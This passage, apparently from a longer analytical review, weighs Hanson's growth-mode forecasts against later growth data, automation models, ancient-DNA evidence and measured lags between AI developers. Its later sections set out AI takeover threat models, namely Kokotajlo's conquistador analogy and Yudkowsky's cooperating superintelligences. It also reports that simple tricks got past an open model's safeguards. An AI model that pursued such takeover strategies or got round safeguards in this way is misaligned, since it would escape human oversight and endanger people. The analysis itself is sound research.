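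A World Bank series also shows growth well below the forecast. In FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, inflation-adjusted output per person rises from $10,542 in 2020 to $11,852 in 2024, or 3.0% a year. Adding population growth of a little under 1% a year puts growth in total output at just under 4%. Starting from 2020 makes even that rate look higher, because the pandemic had cut output that year.

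However, comparing official figures directly with the fit is slightly unfair to Hanson, because the figures leave out De Long's fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods. Spread evenly over 1800 to 2000, that allowance adds about 0.7% a year to growth. If new goods have added as much each year since 2000, the rise to compare with the fit is 2.8-fold.

| | Rise from 2000 to 2025 | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
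|---|---|---|---|
| CES fit | 3.8-fold | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Steady 15-year doubling | 3.2-fold | 4.6% | 15 years |
| Actual, with an allowance for new goods | 2.8-fold | 4.1% | 17 years |
| Actual, official figures | 2.4-fold | 3.5% | 20 years |

### What the shortfall counts against

With the allowance, the CES fit overshoots world product in 2025 by about 36%. Errors of that size are not unusual for this model, since steady growth misses some of De Long's ancient figures by nearly as much. The direction of change is a bigger problem, because the fit has growth rising from 5.0% to 5.7%, while the IMF expected the world economy to grow by only 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Adding 0.7 percentage points for new goods still leaves growth about two percentage points below the fit.

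Growth since 2000 is evidence against the fitted industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which Hanson extrapolated from slower growth. With the rest of the formula unchanged, the industry term would have to double only every eight to ten years to match growth since 2000, and the curve would then fit the twentieth century less well.

Actual growth fits the general idea of growth modes better than it fits the model's forecasts, because the idea requires only that growth stay roughly steady within a mode. A mode that doubles the economy every 15 to 20 years fits both the late twentieth century and the years since. The slowdown is harder to reconcile with a single accelerating curve. But 25 years contain little more than one doubling, which is too short a period to tell whether industrial growth is a stable mode or is gradually slowing.

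Using an industrial doubling time of 20 years instead of 6.3 also changes the forecast for the next mode. On that figure, growth sped up only about 45-fold from farming to industry, and Hanson's three precedents give a next doubling time of between four weeks and five months, instead of about two weeks.

Slower growth also postpones any date calculated by counting doublings. Hanson's 2008 date of about 2075, based on animal brains, required six more doublings. At 20 years each, they would take until about 2128.

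### Erdil's odds of a transition

In 2008, Hanson thought the next transition looked overdue, based on the hunting and farming modes. Erdil used the same two modes in 2022 and reached a much less urgent conclusion.

Erdil assumed that a growth mode has the same chance of ending in each doubling of world product, which means the number of doublings in a mode follows an exponential distribution. Nobody knows the chance per doubling, so he began with a standard prior that favours no particular value. He then updated it using the fact that foraging had lasted 8.9 doublings, farming had lasted 7.5, and industry had lasted about 10 without ending.

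These three numbers add up to 26.4 doublings, in which two modes ended. Erdil estimated the odds by simulation, but his assumptions also lead to an exact formula. The probability of a transition within the next t doublings is:

1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + t))²

The exponent is 2 because two modes have ended. For t = 2, the fraction is 26.4/28.4, or 0.93. Its square is 0.86, which leaves a 14% chance of a transition.

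| Further doublings | Years, at 20 per doubling | Probability of a transition by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7% |
| 2 | 40 | 14% |
| 5 | 100 | 29% |
| 10 | 200 | 47% |
| 20 | 400 | 68% |

The probability of a transition reaches one half after about 11 doublings. Hanson had expected a transition within a century or so, which has a probability of roughly 30% by this calculation.

Hanson and Erdil disagree because they made different assumptions about how modes end. If every mode lasts for about eight doublings, industry has already lasted unusually long and should end soon. If instead the chance of ending is the same in every doubling, no mode is ever overdue, and a long wait suggests that this chance is low, which pushes the expected date further away. Someone who knew only about foraging and farming would have given a new mode a median length of about seven doublings. After watching industry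 last for ten, the same person should expect about eleven more.

Two completed modes are too few to settle which assumption is right. Their similar lengths, 8.9 and 7.5, are only modest evidence that modes have a typical length, because two random draws from an exponential distribution would be at least that close about one time in twelve.

The choice of distribution affects the result far more than small changes to the data. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for a few extremely long modes. With the same three numbers, it gives about a 5% chance of a new mode within two doublings and a median wait of about 175 doublings. He preferred the exponential version because 175 doublings would multiply world product by more than 10^52, which is probably impossible. Hanson's sum of exponentials roughly implies that industry has lasted for seven doublings instead of ten. Using seven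 only raises the exponential version's chance within two doublings from 14% to 15%, although it would change Hanson's "overdue" to "not yet due".

Based on the past two modes alone, the probability of a transition in the next 40 years is therefore perhaps 5% to 15%. The modes don't justify dismissing a transition, but they give little reason to expect one by any particular date.

Erdil treated this 14% chance as a starting point to combine with evidence about AI. He calculated that raising it to 50% would require evidence about six times as likely to appear if a transition were near as if it were not. In 2022, he thought progress in AI fell far short of that. AI has improved greatly since then, so his factor of six is more useful today than his 2022 judgement of the evidence.

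He also gave AI a 65% chance of being the cause if a transition came within about a hundred years. He could not think of another technology as likely to cause one, but he allowed that the cause could be something nobody had noticed, since industry was not growing unusually fast in 1400. He judged from the earlier transitions that people would see signs of a new mode less than half a doubling time in advance, which now means less than ten years.

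### How automation could start a faster mode

Economists have tried to model the cause directly. In most models of growth, output doubles if both machines and workers double. Investment can add machines but not workers, so on its own it eventually adds little to output. AI and robots that could do every job would remove this limit, because investment could then increase everything that produces output.

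In their review of this literature, the economists Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research. In the simplest version, growth would settle at a faster, constant rate, which is what Hanson calls a growth mode.

The growth rate would depend on how quickly machines can produce output equal to their own value. The world's buildings and equipment are now worth roughly two and a half years of output, so they produce about 40% of their value each year, and about 5% of them wear out. Suppose machines did all the work, each produced as much as equipment does now, and half of all output went into building more of them. The stock would then grow by 20% minus the 5% that wears out, or 15% a year. Investing all output would raise this to 35%. For the economy to double every month, machines would have to produce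 their own value in about six weeks, even if nothing were consumed. Automation alone would therefore fall far short of Hanson's forecast, and machines would also have to become about twenty times as productive to reach it.

If machines could automate research, they could help design better machines, which would do better research, and growth might keep accelerating. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson took this possibility seriously and defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year. In 2023, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also judged explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but they did not think high confidence was justified. They were unsure how much scarce land and energy would limit growth and how quickly automation could happen. Growth of 30% a year would still be much slower than Hanson forecast. That is a speedup of about tenfold,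 and the economy would double about every two and a half years.

The main obstacle to endless acceleration is that ideas get harder to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out when feedback would overcome it. In their model, progress in one research sector helps others, so better software, for example, speeds up research on chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

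In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. This suggests that a small amount of automation outside software research may be enough to produce such growth. But the simulation begins with software research already fully automated, so the six years do not include the time needed to get there. Growth in this model also keeps accelerating, so it looks more like the single hyperbolic curve than a new steady mode.

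Trammell and Korinek were more cautious. They concluded that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it by itself if people still had to do the rest of the work.

### Jones's weak links

The economist Charles Jones agrees that AI could accelerate growth but expects this to take decades. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he starts from the steady growth in American income per person that Erdil also cited, about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time without a lasting speedup. He suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

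He attributes this to "weak links" in production, tasks that hold back everything else. People now have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as in the early 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) turned this idea into a model in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They combined tasks using the same kind of CES formula that Hanson used to join his growth modes, but with a power of about −2.3 instead of his 2.4 and 0.094. When the power is negative, the scarcest task caps output. If an economy has two equally important tasks and a machine makes one of them unlimited, output rises by about 35% and no further.

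The size of the gain depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy become infinitely productive, and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third.

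| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |

The gains in the bottom row are far larger, so the argument depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, the gain would be infinite. The formula also describes a single step in which the other tasks don't change. It leaves out, for example, how unlimited cognitive work might affect robotics and, through it, the remaining tasks.

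Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist (2026), describes other limits that AI would not remove, such as the supply of land and natural resources and the pace of political and organisational change.

Weak links also explain why a fast-growing industry usually fails to speed up the whole economy. One example is computer hardware, which Hanson named in 2000 as a possible early sign of the next mode. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones showed that information technology has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of American output since the 1980s. Computers became far more numerous and powerful, but their prices fell so fast that their share of the economy hardly grew. To start a new mode, computing would have to take over enough other tasks to become a large part of the economy.

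### Six years or several decades

To see what happens when automation spreads from task to task, Jones and Tonetti let new ideas improve machines, and let better machines help to produce new ideas. They ran the model with two different rates of improvement:

| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people at a task | 3.6% a year | 9.5% a year |
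| Strength of the feedback (above 1 is explosive) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Longer-run result | Slow acceleration towards 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

The long-run results in the table assume that the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth in both versions eventually slows again to the rate at which people improve.

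The first version looks like business as usual, but its feedback strength of 0.95 is very close to the explosive threshold. A small change in the inputs could push it past that threshold, and some of the inputs are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks American industries had automated and when, a measurement they called "heroic". If automation was half as fast as those estimates, the gap between machines and people in American business falls from 3.6% a year to 0.1%. The model is therefore better at showing how weak links delay an acceleration than at predicting when one will happen. In the May slides, Jones revised the fast version so that growth reaches 13%, up from nearly 10% in the March paper.

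Davidson and colleagues' model reaches infinity in six years, while Jones and Tonetti's takes about four decades even in its fast version. Both groups expect explosive growth if machines take over enough of the work. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent it as long as automation advances quickly enough, and Jones and Tonetti found that it comes once machines have taken over the last weak links. The two groups disagree mainly about how fast machines will learn the tasks that are still hard to automate. Past growth provides little evidence about that, because people kept doing a large share of the work in every past growth mode.

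### Growth figures in late 2026

Output figures show no new growth mode so far. In October, the IMF estimated that world growth would slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026 and recover to 3.4% in 2027, according to a Yicai news report (Hou 2026). War in the Middle East had raised energy prices, while investment in AI was supporting demand. The IMF expected the United States, where much of that investment takes place, to grow 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, partly because of strong productivity.

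The IMF distinguished between two effects of AI on growth. Building data centres and chips raises spending straight away, as any investment boom does. AI raises what the economy can produce only if it makes work more productive, and the IMF thought it was not yet clear whether the boom would do this in the long run. Some of the growth now linked to AI would therefore disappear if investors lost confidence and stopped building.

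American growth is much closer to Jones and Tonetti's slow version than to their fast one, in which income per person was already growing by more than 4% a year at the start. This is evidence that machines across the economy are not yet improving as computers did. It is weaker evidence about the more distant future, because in the slow version growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep some of them.

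## 2008 to 2026: evidence on whether first movers gain less each time

Hanson's case against a local takeover rests on his claim that first movers gained less from each new transition, which cannot be tested with growth figures. He made the claim in 2008, before geneticists could routinely read whole genomes from ancient skeletons. Their work since then shows much more clearly what happened to foragers when farmers arrived.

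### What happened to Europe's foragers

Ancient DNA points to a much higher share of farmer ancestry in western Europe than the 20% to 50% that Hanson gave in *History of Transition Inequality*.

Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared six British foragers with 67 people who lived in Britain after farming arrived there around 4000 BC. The later group had on average about 74% of their ancestry from the early farmers of the Aegean, and each person had more than 56%. The rest came from European foragers, mostly from outside Britain, because the farmers' ancestors had already mixed with foragers as they spread along the Mediterranean. When Brace and colleagues modelled the British farmers as early Iberian farmers with extra forager ancestry, the extra ancestry was only about 10%. They found signs of mixing within the previous ten generations only in western Scotland.

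The 74% therefore measures how well the Aegean farmers' descendants did over their whole migration across Europe. Within Britain, the immigrants probably supplied at least 90% of the later population's ancestry.

*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar replacement in Denmark. Foragers there had kept the same ancestry for about 4,500 years before farmers of Anatolian descent arrived around 5,900 years ago. The farmers had 10% to 35% forager ancestry, mostly from foragers elsewhere. Danish foragers contributed less than about 10% of the ancestry of some farmers, mostly those who lived at least 500 years after the first arrivals, and none to the rest.

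Some foragers did learn to farm. Dragsholm Man, who lived in Denmark around the time of the change to farming, had local forager ancestry, but he ate like a farmer and his grave held farmers' goods. People like him left little trace in later generations.

*Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, a companion to the Danish study, compares more than 1,600 ancient genomes from a much wider area. Farmers almost completely replaced foragers in many places west of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic, while ancestry east of it hardly changed during the same period. For example, *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* reports that ancestry around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine stayed the same for over 4,000 years.

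The eastern cases support Hanson less than they seem to, because many of these people kept foraging. In parts of the east, archaeologists call people "Neolithic" who made pottery but still hunted and gathered. Their survival is evidence that farmers had not moved in, but not that foragers had caught up with farmers.

In other places, farmers and foragers mixed slowly. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* describes repeated mixing over three thousand years. In Iberia, forager ancestry was about 9% after the farmers arrived and later rose to about 20%, according to *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene*.

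| Place | Ancestry after farmers arrived |
|---|---|
| Europe, Africa and Bali (Hanson's 2008 estimate) | 20–50% from invading farmers |
| Britain | About 74% from Aegean farmers, and perhaps 90% or more from immigrants of any ancestry |
| Denmark | 65–90% from farmers, and over 90% from immigrants of any ancestry |
| Iberia | About 91% from farmers at first, about 80% later |
| Lower Dnipro, Ukraine | Almost unchanged |

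A later migration may explain why Hanson's range was so low. About a thousand years after farming reached Denmark, people from the steppe north of the Black Sea arrived and replaced the farmers almost as thoroughly as the farmers had replaced the foragers. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that Danes after this migration got 60% to 85% of their ancestry from the steppe, which leaves 15% to 40% for all the earlier farming peoples combined. A geneticist who studied only these later Danes could easily conclude that the first farmers had gained modestly.

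The steppe migration also gives reason to doubt that descent measures how much people gain from a new growth mode, because the newcomers nearly replaced the farmers without bringing a faster one. Allentoft and colleagues suggest that plague, violence and an earlier fall in population may have helped the newcomers.

### A thousand years next door to farmers

Hanson thought locals survived because they learned the farmers' techniques fast enough. In Britain and Denmark they had plenty of time, since farming reached both places about a thousand years after it reached nearby parts of the Continent. Danish foragers even owned axes that suggest trade with farmers south of the Baltic. But almost none of them took up farming before the farmers came.

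Foragers on the Danish coast may have had little reason to take up farming, because the coast was rich in food. Allentoft and colleagues think it may have supported enough foragers to keep farmers out for a long time. If so, the delay in farming's spread had little to do with secrecy or poor communication, the obstacles Hanson expected to keep shrinking.

The outcome was also far more unequal than the delay alone would produce. A thousand years is 1.1 doublings at farming's pace, so the farmers should have gained a factor of about 2.2 over the foragers by the 2^L calculation for a head start. Instead, they replaced the foragers almost completely because they moved onto the foragers' land. The calculation, which assumes the two groups grow side by side, leaves this out.

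In much of western Europe, the spread of farming was nearly as unequal as the earlier migrations in which, by Hanson's account, one wave of people almost completely displaced another. It was less unequal across the continent as a whole, because foragers in the east kept their land for thousands of years and foragers elsewhere left some descendants. Hanson's claim that farmers gained less than earlier first movers therefore holds in a weaker form, though European genomes can't be used to check his figures for Africa and Bali. The farmers who gained were also a large population spread over many communities, so their success is a poor precedent for a takeover by one small group.

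### Industry measured by descendants, output and land

The higher figures for farming make the fall in first movers' gains from farming to industry look steeper. Farmers supplied three-quarters or more of the ancestry in much of western Europe, while Hanson thought that at most half of the people alive in 2008 descended from the Western Europeans of 1500. But he was comparing regions where farmers had settled with the whole world, including countries where few Europeans settled. In North America and Australia, where Europeans settled in large numbers, they displaced the earlier inhabitants about as thoroughly as farmers had displaced Denmark's foragers.

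Measures other than descent give different answers. The population and output figures below are Maddison's estimates.

| Measure | 1500 | Peak | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe's share of world population | 13% | 15% (1870–1913) | 6% |
| Western Europe's share of world output | 18% | 33% (1870–1913) | 20% |
| Britain's share of world output | 1% | 9% (1870) | 3% |
| Share of the world's land under British rule | 0.1% | About 24% (around 1920) | 0.2% |

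Maddison's figure for Western Europeans' share of world population in 1500 is lower than the 18% Hanson used. If they started at 13%, their share of descendants could have grown up to 3.8-fold before reaching half the world, compared with 2.8-fold from 18%.

Western Europe's share of world output less than doubled, so the gain looks smaller still by this measure, but the figure leaves out Europeans who emigrated. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced a little over half of world output in 1913, about three times Western Europe's share in 1500.

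Britain's record partly supports Hanson's view that the country which started the Industrial Revolution gained little on its neighbours. Britain produced about 13% of Western Europe's output in 1700, 27% in 1870 and 16% in 2001. Its share doubled, then lost most of that gain over several generations as its neighbours imitated it and industrialised.

The result is by far the most unequal when measured by land. Around 1920 Britain had about 2.5% of the world's people and ruled roughly a quarter of its land. By 1914 European states and their former colonies covered about 84% of the world's land. Industry caused only part of this, because Spain and Portugal had conquered much of the Americas and Britain had taken Bengal before there were many factories. But Europeans partitioned Africa after 1880, when they had steamships and machine guns.

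Most of Britain's colonies became independent within a few decades of the Second World War, so the present distribution of land shows little trace of the British Empire. The empire's extent at its peak matters more for the question of a local takeover. Britain could not stop its rivals from industrialising or its colonies from leaving, but an AI with as much control might be able to prevent both.

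The pattern of shrinking gains is therefore clearest when gains are measured by descent, as Hanson measured them, and weakest when they are measured by control over other people. But even then, industry produced several competing empires, none of which ruled the world.

### The conquistadors

Some Europeans gained control over much larger societies before the Industrial Revolution. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued from three such cases that a small AI might take over the world without a huge advantage. He was responding to the view that one project must first grow more powerful than everyone else combined.

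- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he led the final assault on the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him, then through a series of puppets. Spain needed until 1572 to complete its control.
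- Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal by seizing its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he had largely succeeded by 1513.

Kokotajlo did not think better weapons could explain all this. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo guessed that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because of their experience. The Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done.

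He inferred that an AI would not need nanotechnology to take over. It might need only better software for drones, hacking and persuasion, and an advantage in cunning like Cortés's. In one version of his scenario, a human faction with AI advisers defeats its opponents, and by the end the advisers are in charge.

Arguments from growth rates do not account for conquests like these. At farming-era rates, an economy grows by about 0.15% in two years, so Cortés cannot have won by outgrowing the Aztecs. He seized wealth that already existed and turned its owners against one another. The conquests show what Hanson's "predatory" innovations can achieve.

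Several readers replied that disease explained much of the Spanish success. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro reached the Incas during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first accepted the point and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He later dropped that limit after reading three long histories, but did not explain what in them had changed his mind. His best answer is Afonso's success, in which neither plague nor civil war played a part, though Afonso captured ports, which is much less than conquering an empire.

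The number of local allies also matters. About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on the Aztec capital, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so the Spaniards were roughly 1% of the army. Kokotajlo interprets this as diplomacy letting a tiny force direct a huge one. The outcome favours his interpretation over the alternative, that the Spanish joined a revolt by the Aztecs' enemies, because the Spanish later betrayed their allies and ruled them too.

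The comparison with AI is weakest when applied to rivalry between AIs. The Americas had been cut off from Europe and Asia for more than ten thousand years, and the Aztecs had two years to learn about horses, steel and guns. But the conquerors had no great lead over other Europeans. The Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Pizarro's men fought each other in a civil war, and Portugal demoted Afonso. The conquests, like humanity's lead over chimpanzees, are therefore a better precedent for AIs as a group overpowering people than for one AI overpowering the others. Kokotajlo similarly expected that AIs could conquer the world even while competing fiercely with each other.

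### How far apart AI developers are

Researchers can measure the imitation lag in AI directly, usually by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

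Hacking ability has spread more slowly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated for Epoch AI that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar comparisons of general ability going back to 2025.

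| Who measured it | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, more recent models | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These comparisons may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the lag better.

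Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a leading laboratory finished a model three months before releasing it, a three-month lag measured from its release would really be six months.

By restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave defenders several extra months but did not stop a competitor from catching up. The company judged the model to be the first AI that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, and simple tricks got past its safeguards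 in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Competitors can learn from a closed model without seeing its code by using distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers. A company that sells access to its AI therefore also sells examples that competitors can train on. Early farmers and mill owners faced nothing quite like this, because selling grain or cloth taught the buyer little about how to produce it.

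How much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation is disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of distillation, and three American security agencies took up the matter in 2026. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports Moonshot's answer that the gains of the earlier Kimi K3 came from the company's own new designs, including a new training method and changes to how the model processes text. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation.

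That is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without copying, but it does not show how much copying helped. The defences may not have stopped all copying, and Moonshot could still have used answers collected before they were in place. The distinction matters less for Hanson's argument than for the companies, because the leader's head start ends whether a rival copies an advance or makes it independently.

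A leader could stop distillation by refusing to sell access to its best model, but it would then lose income that helps pay for chips and electricity. Hanson expected this kind of dependence on others to restrain a first mover. The restraint would weaken if the leader could earn money by using the model privately, or if investors would pay for years of secret work.

A rival that copies a model also needs the computers to run it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If growth came to depend on how many copies of an AI a developer could run, a Chinese developer with an equally good model could still fall behind.

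### What these lags would be worth

The table applies the 2^L calculation to the lags that researchers have measured for AI. The middle column uses a doubling time of nine months, the figure Bogaart and colleagues give for new AI computing capacity.

| Imitation lag | Leader's gain if the doubling time is 20 years (world product today) | If it is 9 months (new AI computing capacity) | If it is one month (Hanson's next mode) |
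|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.01 | 1.26 | 8 |
| 6.5 months | 1.02 | 1.65 | 90 |
| 10 months | 1.03 | 2.16 | About 1,000 |

At today's growth rate, none of these lags gives a developer a noticeable lead in output. But in an economy that doubled every month, a project that started with 1% of world product would have about 7% after a three-month lag, nearly half after six and a half months, and 91% after ten.

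AI therefore now spreads fast by historical standards, but it takes longer than the six weeks or so that would limit the leader to a gain like Western Europe's. Even a lag of 64 days, the time between the releases of Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, would multiply the leader's relative size by more than four.

Hanson's view could still hold if lags shrank as growth sped up. Rivals would have their own AI engineers, which might repeat the leader's work in days. So far the lag in general ability has stayed at around three or four months, and the figures for the lag in hacking show no steady fall. But nobody has yet observed these lags in an economy growing much faster than before.

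The table also assumes a single leader, but in practice several companies are close to the front. 佘 describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as taking turns having the best closed model in the autumn of 2026. If the lead keeps changing hands, the lag between the top companies is shorter than the lag of open-weight models behind them, and a takeover by just one company is less likely.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky since the debate

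Hanson has continued to reject the idea of a local takeover. *Our Future*, Arjun Panickssery's collection of Hanson's posts, includes several later ones on the subject, including "I Still Don't Get Foom" and "AI Risk, Again". In "AI Risk, Again", from 2023, he still expected many organisations to supply many AIs, each with rivals of similar ability, and thought it very unlikely that one system would suddenly become far more capable than the rest.

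Yudkowsky's argument has come to rely less on a single winner. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he argued that several superintelligent AIs could cooperate with one another and exclude people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his colleague Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it.

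On that view, a short imitation lag offers people little protection. If rivals catch up within weeks, the world gets several dangerous AIs instead of one. Hanson's evidence about first movers concerns only how the leader fares against its competitors, so it could be entirely right and still not show that people would be safe from them all.
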